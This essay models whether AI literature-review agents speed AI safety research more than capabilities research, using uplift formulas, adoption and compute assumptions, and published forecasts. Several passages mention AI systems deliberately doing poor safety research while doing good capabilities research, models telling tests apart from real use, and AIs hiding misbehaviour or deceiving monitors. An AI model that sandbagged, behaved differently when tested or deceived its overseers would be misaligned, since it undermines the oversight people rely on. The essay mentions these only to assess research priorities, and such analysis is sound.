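# Measuring whether AI research-synthesis tools speed AI safety research more than capabilities research

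## The question and why it is asked

Research-synthesis tools are AI systems that find, read and summarise research literature for a user. Scientists in most fields can now use them, including the two groups who work on AI itself. Safety researchers try to make AI systems behave as their makers intend and to limit the harm the systems can do. Capabilities researchers try to make AI systems able to do more, or to do the same more cheaply. Many people who worry about advanced AI think safety research needs to keep pace with capabilities research, so for them the value of a tool that speeds up both depends on which gains more, and by how much. Measurements of this difference are hard to find.

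### From a question to a cited report

Suppose a researcher wants to know which methods of training a language model to follow instructions still work when users phrase their instructions oddly. Without help, she would spend a few days searching, skimming and taking notes. A deep-research agent, a research-synthesis tool that runs many searches on its own and returns a cited report, takes over most of that work.

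She starts by describing the report she wants. According to OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT*, she can restrict the agent to certain websites or upload papers she already has. ChatGPT then drafts a research plan, which she can change before the search begins, perhaps by deleting a section on the history of the field. According to CIOL's *Google Opens Gemini Deep Research To Developers Through Interactions API*, Google's agent plans queries, reviews the results, detects gaps and keeps searching until it has a comprehensive answer. Her first searches might turn up papers on training from human ratings. If two of these use a test made of reworded instructions, which the plan never mentioned, the agent might look for other papers with the same test and find one that reports the opposite result. She can follow along and interrupt to change the focus. At the end she has a structured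 report with links to its sources, and she still has to check that the sources support its claims.

A single run can be large. *60 хвилин замість тижня роботи*, an article on the Ukrainian technology site Highload, reports that Google's standard agent takes up to 20 minutes and about 80 searches, and that its heavier version, Deep Research Max, takes up to an hour and 160 searches.

Most people use these agents through a general chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini. Developers can also build Google's two agents into their own software, connect them to private databases and switch off web access, as The Decoder's *Google launches Deep Research and Deep Research Max agents* explains. Publishers sell tools that search only scholarly text. Elsevier's LeapSpace, launched in January 2026, draws on more than 20 million full-text articles and books. R&D World's *Elsevier expands LeapSpace with writing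 coach and Claim Radar* (2026) describes a feature that splits a user's draft into separate claims and marks each one as supported, mixed or contradicted by the literature. Other products serve a single field, such as Causaly's agents for the life sciences (Causaly, 2026). Some agents are free to run, such as Tongyi DeepResearch, an open-source agent from the Chinese company Alibaba, which an IBM engineer praised as something "you can run on a personal workstation" (McConnon, *Deep research on a dime*).

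### Two fields with a blurred border

Some projects clearly belong to one field. A safety researcher might test whether a model hides misbehaviour from the people overseeing it. (Alignment research is the part of safety research that studies what AI systems aim at, as opposed to what they can do.) A capabilities researcher might look for a way to train the same model with half the computing power. But these definitions classify research by its purpose, and a finding can be useful to people who have a different purpose.

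Instruction-following is the standard example of work that serves both safety and capabilities. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) treats it as something safety research can provide, since people can use an AI system for defense only if it does what they ask. It also makes a chatbot a better product, which is reason enough for a company to pay for it. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, probably belongs on the border too, because it may expose a dangerous tendency in a model or show an engineer why the model is bad at arithmetic. Automated checking of AI-written code probably does as well. It catches errors that human reviewers miss and frees those reviewers for other work, but Chan and colleagues point out that people may well spend the freed time on advancing capabilities.

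The researcher with the question about oddly phrased instructions could work in either safety or capabilities, and her request and the report would read the same. This makes measurement harder, because someone who classifies instruction-following as safety could get a different answer from someone who classifies it as capabilities, even with identical data. The overlap also means that a tool that helped only safety researchers would still help capabilities researchers a little through the published safety results. Economists call this a spillover.

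### Why the order of arrival matters

The argument for asking this question predates AI research-synthesis tools. In *Existential Risks*, Nick Bostrom (2002) argued that people probably cannot prevent the development of a technology that is feasible and has large commercial potential, but that they can influence how fast various technologies develop and perhaps in which order. He therefore proposed "differential technological development", slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. For biotechnology, this meant promoting vaccines, sensors and diagnostics while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

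Two decades later, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the idea into a proposal for governments and research funders. Their model is low-emission technology, which societies have advanced to curb climate change. They suggest looking across a whole portfolio of technologies, delaying or halting those that raise a given risk and favouring three kinds that lower it. Safety technologies modify the risky technology, as carbon capture does to a fossil-fuel power plant. Defensive technologies protect against it, and substitutes do the same job with less danger. Sandberg, one of the co-authors, writes in *Differential Technology Development* that he sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long-range sea voyages. He thinks the reverse order would have spared the New World its massive pandemics.

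The proposal requires that someone can foresee what a technology will do and that someone can change when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues found that both are "sometimes viable". *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), the version of their paper published in a peer-reviewed journal, keeps both conditions.

The first condition is the hard one for a literature tool to meet. Bostrom listed information technology and the augmentation of human intelligence among the things worth pursuing as vigorously as possible, because they make people smarter individually and collectively. By that reasoning, a better way to read papers is good as long as it works. But in the same section he wrote that developments which advance offence and defence equally are neutral from a security perspective. If a tool made every AI researcher a fifth more productive, whatever they worked on, the second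 remark would seem to apply rather than the first.

*Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) makes a similar point about superintelligence. Bostrom had argued for getting superintelligence early because it would speed up nanotechnology and so shorten the dangerous period before defences against nanotechnology exist. Nielsen replied that if superintelligence helps the offence more than the defence, it "simply makes the situation worse". By the same reasoning, the question about a research-synthesis tool is whether it helps safety research more than capabilities research, rather than just whether it is useful.

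Nielsen doubts that people can settle such questions by judging a technology's character. He had heard well-informed people call brain-computer interfaces "obviously" defensive and others call them "obviously" offensive. Many analysts thought that Reagan's missile shield, which sounds defensive, would make an American first strike more likely. People could easily disagree about literature tools in the same way, with one person picturing a safety researcher catching up on neglected work and another picturing a large company's engineers mining every paper for efficiency tricks. Both pictures are plausible, which is a reason to want data.

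Even if a tool sped up safety and capabilities research equally, that wouldn't show it was harmless. Safety research might fall no further behind in relative terms, but courts, regulators and schools would have less time to respond. Chan and colleagues note that human institutions take years to understand a new technology and respond to it, and that this may not speed up just because the research does.

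### The dual-use worry and the usual reply

A tool is dual-use when people can use it for harm as well as good. The harm here is faster progress in capabilities without matching progress in safety, and people who build tools for safety researchers have had it in mind from early on. In 2022 a team from AI Safety Camp, a programme that helps newcomers into the field, planned a set of language-model tools for alignment researchers and surveyed those researchers about what they wanted. The team named dual use for capabilities research as a central danger of anything that raises research productivity. It responded by tailoring the tools to the safety community, leaving the specific methods unpublished and keeping most of the project private, although it did release its dataset of alignment texts. The team also expected a more powerful language model to be released. Ideally, people would use the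 tools disproportionately for alignment work in the first six months after that release, though the team hoped the tools would be useful sooner.

Offering a tool to safety researchers first is differential technological development on a very small scale. It only helps to the extent that the tool is better than what everyone else can already use. In late 2026 that includes the agents in ChatGPT and Gemini, as well as an open-source agent that people can use without any company's permission. Sandberg reviewed historical attempts to restrict technologies and found that they tend to fail when a technology is "lightweight", when the incentives to get it are strong and when many parties are involved. Literature tools fit that description rather well. A private tool could still give safety researchers a head start, but probably a short one.

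Building for safety researchers looks more promising. Many alignment researchers publish mainly on a web forum, so a product that searches only peer-reviewed literature, as LeapSpace does, would miss much of what they need to read. A tool that covered the forum and handled its vocabulary might help them a lot and be of little use to someone optimising training runs. Causaly at least shows that a company can build for a single field. But one respondent to the 2022 survey suspected that tools for digesting large literatures would help alignment less than other, possibly harmful, research. Arguing about the builders' intentions can't resolve this disagreement. The reply to the dual-use worry is a prediction that a tailored tool will help safety research more than capabilities research, and testing it requires a way to measure the difference.

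### Uplift, adoption and output

The usual measure is uplift, which is a researcher's output with a tool divided by the output the same researcher would have had without it. An uplift of 1 means the tool made no difference. The output without the tool is a counterfactual baseline, so nobody observes it. It depends on what else the researcher would have used, which in 2026 might be an ordinary chatbot and a good search engine. The differential effect is the uplift in safety research divided by the uplift in capabilities research. If safety researchers get an uplift of 1.3 and capabilities researchers 1.2 (invented numbers), the differential effect is about 1.08, so safety gains slightly more.

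Adoption, the share of researchers in a field who use the tool, can be higher in capabilities even when uplift is higher in safety. Suppose safety researchers who use the tool get an uplift of 1.5 and capabilities researchers who use it get 1.2, but only one in five safety researchers uses it, compared with nine in ten capabilities researchers. Among users, the ratio of safety uplift to capabilities uplift is 1.25. But if everyone started out equally productive, each field's total output rises by 10 percent in safety and 18 percent in capabilities. Comparing the effect on the two fields therefore requires both uplift and adoption figures.

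Adoption figures are also much easier to collect, which is probably why people so often use them in place of the other measures. Chan and colleagues cite a survey in which 47 percent of software developers use AI tools daily, and Google's statement that AI generates half of its new code, but they still consider the extent of automation and its effects uncertain. *Position* (2026), a paper on why adopting AI does not guarantee higher productivity, recommends that researchers specify when, and for which users, a gain holds.

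Raw output can also mislead, because a field that publishes twice as many papers after hiring twice as many people may have gained nothing from its tools. Users' own reports are a more direct measure, but still an inadequate one. R&D World quotes an Elsevier survey in which 97 percent of 556 LeapSpace users said they saved time, and more than half of those said they saved over half of their research time. These are the vendor's figures, from people who had chosen to use the product and had to guess how long the work would have taken without it. Even if accurate, the figures don't help compare one group of researchers with another.

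### What anyone has measured so far

There is little direct evidence on the difference between the two fields. In March 2026 Chan and colleagues wrote that it is unclear whether productivity improvements differ between safety teams and other teams, and urged AI companies to start tracking this.

Two papers from the following autumn suggest that an answer was still far off. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) breaks AI progress that feeds on itself into three links, rates the one from more capable AI to more research effort as the hardest to measure, and calls for new data from a randomised trial. The paper treats AI research as a whole. Comparing two parts of it would take two such measurements, each precise enough to make the difference between them meaningful. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models safety and capabilities research side by side. In one scenario,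 moving all computing power into safety research multiplies its share of that power by 20 but its rate of learning by only about 2.7. The figures follow from judgments in a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the paper states that they "are not estimates".

The gap is wider still for research-synthesis tools. Chan and colleagues wrote about AI assistance with every stage of research and development, but the benchmarks available to them mostly tested software engineering. Reading is a different task from coding, and safety and capabilities researchers may divide their time between the two differently. A company could know exactly how much faster its safety and capabilities teams write code with AI and still not know which team benefits more from a cited report.

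## What exactly should be measured

A research-synthesis tool directly saves time only on literature work. How much it helps a researcher depends on the share of her time she spends finding, reading and summarising papers (w) and how many times faster she does that work with the tool (g).

### From reading time to a field's gain

Take the time she needs for some amount of work without the tool as 1. The part that has nothing to do with literature still takes her 1 − w. The literature part used to take w and now takes w/g. So the same work takes her 1 − w + w/g, and her uplift is the inverse of that:

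U = 1 / (1 − w + w/g)

Engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when they speed up only one part.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the tool makes literature work three times faster for everyone, and that this work takes up 20 percent of safety researchers' time and 5 percent of capabilities researchers' time. U is then about 1.154 in safety and 1.034 in capabilities, and the differential effect is about 1.115.

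The speed-up g has to include the researcher's own time. If a review used to take her six hours, and she now spends half an hour on the request and the report and an hour and a half checking the sources, g is 3, even if the agent finished its part in twenty minutes. Beyond a certain point, increasing g adds little uplift, because the rest of the work takes as long as before. A tool that did all the literature work instantly would give an uplift of 1.25 in safety and 1.053 in capabilities.

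The share w must be the share of time the researcher spent on literature before having the tool. Suppose a survey finds that people who already use the tool spend 20 percent of their time on literature. If their mix of work has not changed, the same work would have taken 0.8 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.4 times as long without the tool, so their uplift is 1.4 rather than 1.154. *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026), a draft by an economist at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, shows how large this error can get. With a fixed mix of work, a fivefold speed-up on a tenth of someone's time raises output by 8.7 percent if the tenth is the share before the tool, and by 40 percent if it is the share afterwards. The error need not cancel out between fields. If a survey covered safety researchers before they adopted the tool and capabilities researchers afterwards, shares of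 20 and 5 percent would mean a differential effect of about 1.05, but putting both shares into the formula would still give 1.115.

The average uplift across a field also depends on the adoption rate, a. If all researchers are equally productive and non-users gain nothing, the average is 1 + a(U − 1). With adoption of 60 percent in safety and 90 percent in capabilities, the averages are 1.092 and 1.031, and the differential effect falls to about 1.06. If capabilities adoption stayed at 90 percent, the two fields would gain equally when safety adoption was about 20 percent.

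This average can be wrong even when w, g and a are all correct, because the people who adopt a literature tool are probably the ones who read most. Suppose the 60 percent of safety researchers who use it spend 30 percent of their time on literature and the rest spend 5 percent. The field's average share is still 20 percent, but the users' uplift is 1.25 and the field's average uplift is 1.15, not 1.092. So a survey should ask the same people about their reading time and use of the tool.

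### Why the ratio matters when capabilities gain more in total

Suppose there are 600 safety researchers and 30,000 capabilities researchers (also invented numbers), and all of them use the tool. With the same uplifts as before, safety gains the equivalent of about 92 researchers and capabilities about 1,034. Since capabilities gains about eleven times as much, one could reasonably say that the tool mostly helped capabilities. But it also lowers the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers from 50 to 1 to the equivalent of about 45 to 1.

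Which comparison matters depends on what one wants to know. The worry behind the whole question is that some dangerous level of capability will arrive before enough safety work is finished, and for that worry the ratio is the right one. Let capabilities researchers do C researcher-years of work a year and safety researchers S, and let the dangerous level take K researcher-years of capabilities work. It arrives after K/C years, and by then safety researchers have done S × K/C researcher-years. With the tool, capabilities work goes U_c times faster and safety work U_s times faster, so the safety work finished by the time the level arrives is

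(S × U_s) × K / (C × U_c) = (S × K/C) × (U_s / U_c)

The tool multiplies the finished safety work by the differential effect. The sizes of the fields affect how much safety work is multiplied, but not the multiplier. If the capability level takes 90,000 researcher-years, it arrives after three years without the tool, when safety researchers have done 1,800 researcher-years of work. With the tool, it arrives after 2.9 years, when they have done about 2,008. Safety research is further along when the level arrives, even though capabilities researchers gained far more in total.

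The total still matters. Whatever the ratio is, U_c alone determines how much sooner the level arrives (about five weeks in this example) and so how much time courts and regulators lose.

The calculation also treats researcher-years as interchangeable, which may not be true of some safety work. The tool does almost nothing for a theorist who reads little and needs to work through a chain of ideas in order, and she now has 2.9 years instead of three. The field as a whole can gain while some of its slowest and possibly most important projects lose time.

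### Growth and spillover

So far the rates of work have been constant, apart from the one-off boost from the tool. In practice they change, and faster growth in capabilities makes the tool look slightly better for safety. Suppose capabilities progress speeds up by a factor of 1.6 every year for other reasons, while safety work stays level. (Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, estimates that growth in computing power alone contributes this factor to AI research.) A 3 percent boost to capabilities work then shortens the time to reach the capability level by only about 2 percent, because most of the work falls near the end, when progress is fastest. The tool now multiplies the safety work finished by then by about 1.13 rather than 1.115. But the level also arrives after about 1.8 years rather than three, which leaves less time for safety work.

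A feedback loop has the opposite effect. If better AI speeds up capabilities research, which in turn produces better AI, an early boost to capabilities compounds, and U_c understates its effect. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that for progress to keep accelerating without more people or computing power, each one-point rise on a common index of AI capabilities would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. A rough calculation puts the recent figure at about 9 percent and rising. Below the threshold, the boost from the tool still carries into later research but eventually fades. Better models would speed up safety research too, so the effect on the ratio depends on which field gains more from them.

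The derivation also assumes that neither field's results help the other. If 30 percent of safety work also advances capabilities, as work on instruction-following might, that adds the equivalent of 180 people to the example's capabilities field of 30,000, and the differential effect falls only from 1.1154 to 1.1146. Spillover in the other direction matters much more because the capabilities field is so large. If just 1 percent of capabilities work also helps safety, that adds the equivalent of 300 people to a safety field of 600. The tool speeds up their contribution only by the capabilities uplift, so the differential effect drops to about 1.08.

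These are averages, and a single safety technique that every company adopts could matter more to capabilities than the average suggests. But the asymmetry seems real, and some people think the spillover into safety is much larger than 1 percent. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out an argument of this kind for their opponents, who want their country to race to build human-level AI. The argument is that alignment research advances mostly when frontier AI does, because alignment researchers need powerful models to study and because those models could eventually do some of the research. If that were entirely true, the amount of safety work finished before AI reached a given capability level would depend mostly on the level. The differential effect would then be close to 1 for almost any tool, and there would be little point in measuring reading time precisely.

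### When computing power is the limit

A researcher who finishes her reading sooner may only end up waiting longer for her experiments. Kwa therefore distinguishes the uplift of a researcher from the speed-up of research as a whole, which also depends on computing power. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which the overall speed-up is the speed-up of labour to the power 0.55, multiplied by the growth in computing power to the power 0.45. With computing power fixed, doubling the pace of research takes a researcher uplift of about 3.5. (Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his modelling.)

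On this formula the capabilities uplift of 1.034 shrinks to 1.019. What happens to the ratio depends on whether safety research needs computing power to the same degree:

| Where computing power limits progress | Safety speed-up | Capabilities speed-up | Differential effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither field | 1.154 | 1.034 | 1.115 |
| Both fields | 1.082 | 1.019 | 1.062 |
| Capabilities only | 1.154 | 1.019 | 1.133 |
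| Safety only | 1.082 | 1.034 | 1.046 |

So a tool could give the same researchers the same uplifts and still have very different effects on the order of arrival. Which row is closest to the truth depends on how the two fields work, and the exponent is also uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* shows that if a company spends its research budget efficiently, the exponent on each input equals that input's share of spending. It also cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. An exponent of one third in both fields would cut the differential effect to about 1.04.

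Other evidence suggests a looser limit. In its baseline model, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that labour and computing power are strong substitutes in AI research, so more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. It warns that this may not hold if progress depends on experiments at the scale of the largest models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers the evidence inconclusive. As an easy way to gather more, it suggests asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. Asking safety and capabilities managers separately would give a rough exponent for each field.

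A literature tool may also ease the shortage of computing power. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* concluded from interviews with AI researchers that computing power for experiments will probably be a bottleneck, but that AI labour could get much more out of it by designing experiments better and choosing better projects. If a tool's report shows that another group already tried an experiment and failed, a researcher can drop it and save computing power as well as time. The formula for U counts only hours, so it misses the saved computing power. I expect this omission to matter most where experiments need a lot of computing power, which is a reason to ask researchers about the experiments they dropped as well as the hours they saved.

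### Trading reading for experiments

The formula for U also assumes that the researcher keeps the same mix of work, so that 10 percent more reviews go with 10 percent more experiments. Cunningham shows that this is the least favourable case for the tool. If extra reading can partly replace experiments, she can move time towards reading, which is now cheap, and gain more. His general formula is

U = ((1 − w) + w × g^(ε − 1))^(1/(ε − 1))

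Here ε is the elasticity of substitution, an economist's measure of how readily someone swaps one thing for another when their relative cost changes. At 0 she can't swap at all, and the formula reduces to the earlier one. At 1 the share of time she spends reading stays the same, and above 1 it rises. With the invented shares and a speed-up of 3, the results are:

| Elasticity of substitution | Safety uplift | Capabilities uplift | Differential effect |
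|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed mix) | 1.154 | 1.034 | 1.115 |
| 1 | 1.246 | 1.056 | 1.179 |
| 2 | 1.400 | 1.100 | 1.273 |
| Unlimited | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The last row is unrealistic because it assumes that reading is as good as any other kind of research, so everyone reads all day and both fields gain equally. Reading about a training run only occasionally saves someone from doing it, so an elasticity well below 1 seems more plausible to me than one above 1. The fixed-mix formula is then roughly right, and if it errs, it probably understates the gain in both fields. The elasticity could also differ between fields. If it were 1 in safety and 0 in capabilities, the differential effect would be about 1.20 with no change in anyone's reading time.

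### A head start

Suppose safety researchers get the tool six months before capabilities researchers, the lead the AI Safety Camp team had in mind. In the example, the dangerous level then arrives about six days later than if both fields got the tool at once. Safety researchers finish about 12 more researcher-years of work, and the differential effect rises from 1.115 to 1.122.

The gain is small because the tool does little for capabilities researchers, so they lose little by waiting. With a tool that gave both fields an uplift of 1.154, equal access would leave the ratio at 1, and the same six-month head start would raise it to about 1.026, or 46 extra researcher-years. A head start therefore helps most with the tools that capabilities researchers have the strongest reason to copy. The gain also shrinks as the horizon lengthens. If the level were ten years away, the same head start with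 the second tool would raise the ratio to only about 1.008.

### Faster work and more valuable work

A tool that makes reviews faster also changes which reviews people do, so time saved, the measure assumed so far, may be a poor measure of research gained.

Suppose a safety researcher with a 40-hour week used to spend eight hours writing four literature reviews, at two hours each. With the tool a review takes her 40 minutes, so she now writes twelve in the same eight hours and still spends the other 32 hours on everything else. Without the tool, this week's work would have taken her 56 hours, so her speed uplift, measured on what she does now, is 56/40 = 1.4. But the eight extra reviews are on questions she never thought worth two hours. If each is worth 48 minutes of her ordinary work, her week is worth 46.4 ordinary hours, and her value uplift is 46.4/40 = 1.16.

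A capabilities researcher who writes one review a week saves 80 minutes on it and spends them on ordinary work. His uplift is 1.033 in both speed and value. The differential effect is 1.35 measured by speed and 1.12 measured by value. If the safety researcher's extra reviews are worth only ten minutes each, her value uplift is also 1.033. The tool then has no differential effect, although the speed measure still gives 1.35.

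Cunningham's own use of ChatGPT is a more extreme case. He imagines spending five minutes a day on literature reviews that would otherwise have taken him eight hours, which seems to double his productivity, since he gets through sixteen hours of work in an eight-hour day. He thinks his real gain is much smaller, because he wouldn't otherwise have spent time on most of these reviews.

METR (2026) calls such work "Cadillac tasks", things people do only because AI has made them quick. It measures time saved separately on the tasks people did before they had AI and on the tasks they do now, and shows that the gain in value should lie between the two. In its example, a software engineer splits the day between writing documents and writing code, and AI makes the code twice as fast. The uplift is 33 percent on the old tasks and 50 percent on the new ones. If AI instead makes the code five times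 faster, and the code originally took five times as long as a document, the figures are 67 and 200 percent, with a value gain of 124 percent under METR's assumptions about what the work is worth. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) prove these bounds in *Formal Uplift* and show that Cadillac tasks can make the new-task figure overstate the gain in value by any factor.

The ordering holds only for people who divide their time well and know how much the tool helps them. The researcher with the ten-minute reviews is an exception, since her value uplift is below the 1.154 she would have on her old tasks. Changes in tasks can affect even a careful trial. METR (2026), an update on its experiments with software developers, reported that some developers had started choosing different kinds of tasks to suit AI agents, so differences in time within the trial may not match differences in value.

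Value is harder to measure than time, particularly in safety research, which has no natural unit of output. Cunningham and Whitfill offer a definition that doesn't need one. It divides the time a researcher would need to produce equally valuable work without the tool by the time she needs with it. She still has to judge what counts as equally valuable, but she doesn't have to put a number on the value.

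Time measurements alone can still bound the differential effect. Dividing the safety uplift on old tasks by the capabilities uplift on new tasks gives a low estimate, and dividing the safety uplift on new tasks by the capabilities uplift on old tasks gives a high one. For the two researchers above, the range is 1.12 to 1.35. If the low estimate is above 1 and both groups choose their tasks sensibly, safety research gains more. The range widens as people take on more Cadillac tasks.

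## How the two fields differ, and which is predicted to gain more

The uplift formula depends on the share of time that safety and capabilities researchers spend on literature, but good figures are hard to find. People have instead argued from how the two fields work. Most of these arguments concern AI assistance in general, and most conclude that capabilities research will speed up first. They are less convincing for a tool that only finds and summarises papers.

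### People and papers

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that technical safety research has about 600 full-time equivalents, up from 300 in 2022, and that another 500 or so do non-technical work such as policy. The technical figure comes from a list of 70 organisations, whose combined staff grew by about 21 percent a year. Figures for capabilities research are much rougher. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an older forum essay, estimated "plausibly 100,000" people against 300 in alignment, and noted that 30,000 had attended a single machine-learning conference. Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that the people working to make AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight.

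A commenter who does technical safety research at a university objected that the count of 600 covers only organisations known for safety, and the post's author agreed. Conference papers suggest that it misses many people. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to sort all 55,794 papers accepted by three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019. It found 9 safety papers in 2019 and 999 in 2026, with one of the 2026 conferences still to come, and safety's share rose from 0.3 to 8.3 percent. A check of 954 of the 2026 papers found ties to a known safety organisation or funder in only 150. The check missed some ties, but most people who write safety papers probably work outside the organisations in the headcount.

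The safety literature is small and very young. About 43 percent of the safety papers at these conferences since 2019 date from 2026. Other papers outnumber them 23 to one, though some of those are about fairness or truthfulness rather than capabilities. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, uses a much broader definition and counts about 45,000 safety articles between 2018 and 2023, which is still only about 2 percent of AI research. A capabilities researcher has far more papers than she could read, so a tool might save her more time. A safety researcher has less to read, but the surveys and reading lists she might otherwise rely on go out of date quickly.

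### Where the work appears

Much safety research appears as preprints, workshop papers, reports and blog posts rather than conference papers, so conference counts are a poor guide to the size of the field. Only 9 of the 2,328 safety papers in the conference data are about control, which designs safeguards meant to hold even when an AI is trying to get round them. Another 5 are about model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study them.

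Work this scattered is easy to miss. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke collected research posts from the main websites of OpenAI and Anthropic and papers from Google DeepMind's index, then had a language model classify them by title. He found that the safety share of Anthropic's posts was falling. A commenter pointed out that Anthropic puts many of its safety posts only on a separate alignment site, which his program hadn't searched. A literature tool that searched only the obvious places would also miss such work, and its user might never find out.

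Capabilities research has the opposite problem. Its public literature is huge and well indexed. But another commenter on Finke's analysis argued that the leading companies rarely publish work that improves their best models, whereas Finke had expected at least the successful results to appear after about six months. If the commenter is right, a university researcher with a literature tool gets a good summary of only what companies chose to release. A company employee can do better, because the company can connect an agent to its internal documents, as Google already lets customers do with private databases. The most useful of these documents may be a colleague's notes on a failed training run. Anyone studying published papers would miss the employee's gain.

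### The case for capabilities research

The most detailed forecast is in a forum post, *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* It predicts the order in which AI will make ten areas of AI research ten times faster. The five safety areas are interpretability, alignment theory, control, tests for dangerous capabilities, and scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI systems that outperform their supervisors). The five capabilities areas are pre-training algorithms, post-training methods, data generation, training efficiency, and agent scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it carry out tasks).

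The forecaster scored each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, where 10 means easiest to speed up. They skimmed papers and read deep-research reports about daily work in each area, then averaged their own scores with scores from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. Each area's final score is a weighted average of the seven factors. The table shows each field's average scores and how much each factor adds to capabilities research's lead. The field averages for single factors and the last column are calculated from the post's scores and weights.

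| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capabilities | Effect on the capabilities lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.52 | 5.57 | +0.01 |
| Engineering rather than new insight | 1.5 | 4.94 | 7.09 | +0.38 |
| Data that AI can learn from | 0.2 | 3.25 | 6.80 | +0.08 |
| Clear, quick feedback | 2.5 | 3.43 | 7.50 | +1.18 |
| Labour, not computing power, is scarce | 2.5 | 8.07 | 4.45 | −1.05 |
| Low risk of sabotage by the AI | 0.4 | 1.20 | 8.60 | +0.34 |
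| Companies want it automated | 0.5 | 3.95 | 9.13 | +0.30 |
| Weighted average | | 5.21 | 6.45 | +1.24 |

The most important difference between the two fields is the feedback researchers get. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why this differs. Capabilities researchers train a model, score it on a benchmark, change the training and repeat. For alignment researchers, the equivalent would be to deploy an advanced AI where it could do serious harm and see whether it does. Since they can't do that, they study proxies, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge what the results imply about the advanced AI. Chan and colleagues also think safety may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure, particularly if AI systems hide their misbehaviour. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare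 and colleagues, 2026) supports this worry, since it describes models that increasingly tell tests apart from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable.

Some safety research has a quick feedback loop. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents worked on ten known failures that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can score. The paper cautions that the results may not carry over to open-ended research, where supervision is hard.

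The next premise is that AI is better at engineering than at new ideas, and that capabilities research has more engineering in it. One commenter doubted the second claim, arguing that capabilities research also needs taste. He said the forecast's five areas all belong to the current way of building language models and leave out breakthroughs like the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's models, or the scaling experiments that followed at OpenAI. The forecaster agreed that the forecast becomes much less relevant if progress comes from a different approach.

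The case also assumes that companies will put more effort into automating capabilities research because it improves what they sell, which seems hard to dispute. The sabotage premise is weaker. Safety scores so badly on that factor because a misaligned AI might deliberately do poor safety research while doing good capabilities research. A commenter replied that there is a real chance AI systems won't behave this way, in which case the factor shouldn't count against safety at all. The forecaster halved the factor's weight and said that removing it wouldn't change the conclusion. The table supports this, since the lead without the factor is still 0.94.

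The same commenter also thought that the feedback advantage of capabilities research will shrink. When AI can do week-long tasks, testing whether a new model is better at them will take a week unless researchers find a quicker measure. Many safety tests are shorter. The commenter made exceptions for training efficiency, where the model's ability stays fixed, and for pre-training, which already has a quick measure in how well a model predicts text.

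The forecast took about a week, its result is sensitive to the weights, and the forecaster asks readers to take its conclusions lightly. The ranking also mixes areas from the two fields. Agent scaffolding comes first, with 7.35, and alignment theory last, with 4.04. But pre-training algorithms, the area that most depends on computing power, scores 5.37, which is lower than interpretability, control and dangerous-capability tests. The forecaster thinks people can change the order, and is most excited about engineers who care about safety building tools for safety research. They concede that such tools might well speed up capabilities research too, but expect them to favour safety strongly. The prediction describes what happens by default, so someone who accepts it could still build a literature tool tailored to safety research.

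*Why I don't believe Superalignment will work* is more pessimistic. It argues that AI would have to become good at alignment research long before it became dangerous, although people still struggle to understand the alignment problem themselves. Even a slow transition to superhuman AI might take only months or years, leaving little time for AI to catch up on safety.

### The case for safety research

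One argument is that safety research is hard to enter because its literature is scattered. Suppose a new researcher wants to know whether anyone has tried to stop a model from deceiving its monitors by training it on examples of honest behaviour. She may have to search conference papers, preprints, a forum and several company blogs, and each may use a different name for the same idea. A researcher with five years' experience already knows where to look. A tool that covered all these sources would save the newcomer a lot of time but the experienced researcher little.

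How much this matters depends on the share of newcomers in each field. Suppose, with invented numbers, that newcomers in both fields spend 40 percent of their time on literature, that everyone else spends 10 percent, and that the tool makes this work three times faster. The uplift is then 1.36 for newcomers and 1.07 for everyone else. If nobody left either field, growth of 21 percent a year would mean that about 17 percent of people at safety organisations had arrived within the last year. If capabilities research grew by 10 percent a year, its share would be about 9 percent. The differential effect would be only 1.02. If half of all safety researchers were newcomers, it would be 1.11. A share that high isn't absurd, given how many safety papers now come from people without ties to the established organisations, but those people may be experienced in AI research and need less help than a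 beginner.

All this supports a tool that covers safety sources properly, but it doesn't show that existing tools favour safety. A general agent that handles forum posts badly would help a capabilities researcher more than a safety researcher.

The argument from computing power is that capabilities researchers who save time will spend it waiting for experiments. In the forecast, this factor nearly cancels the feedback advantage, but it matters much less for a literature tool. In the earlier worked example, limiting computing power in capabilities research alone raised the differential effect from 1.115 to just 1.133, because the tool gave capabilities researchers an uplift of only 1.034 without the limit. If general AI assistance tripled the output of researchers in both fields, the same limit would produce a differential effect of about 1.64. So the computing-power argument for optimism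 about safety, if it is right, applies mostly to AI that writes code and runs experiments.

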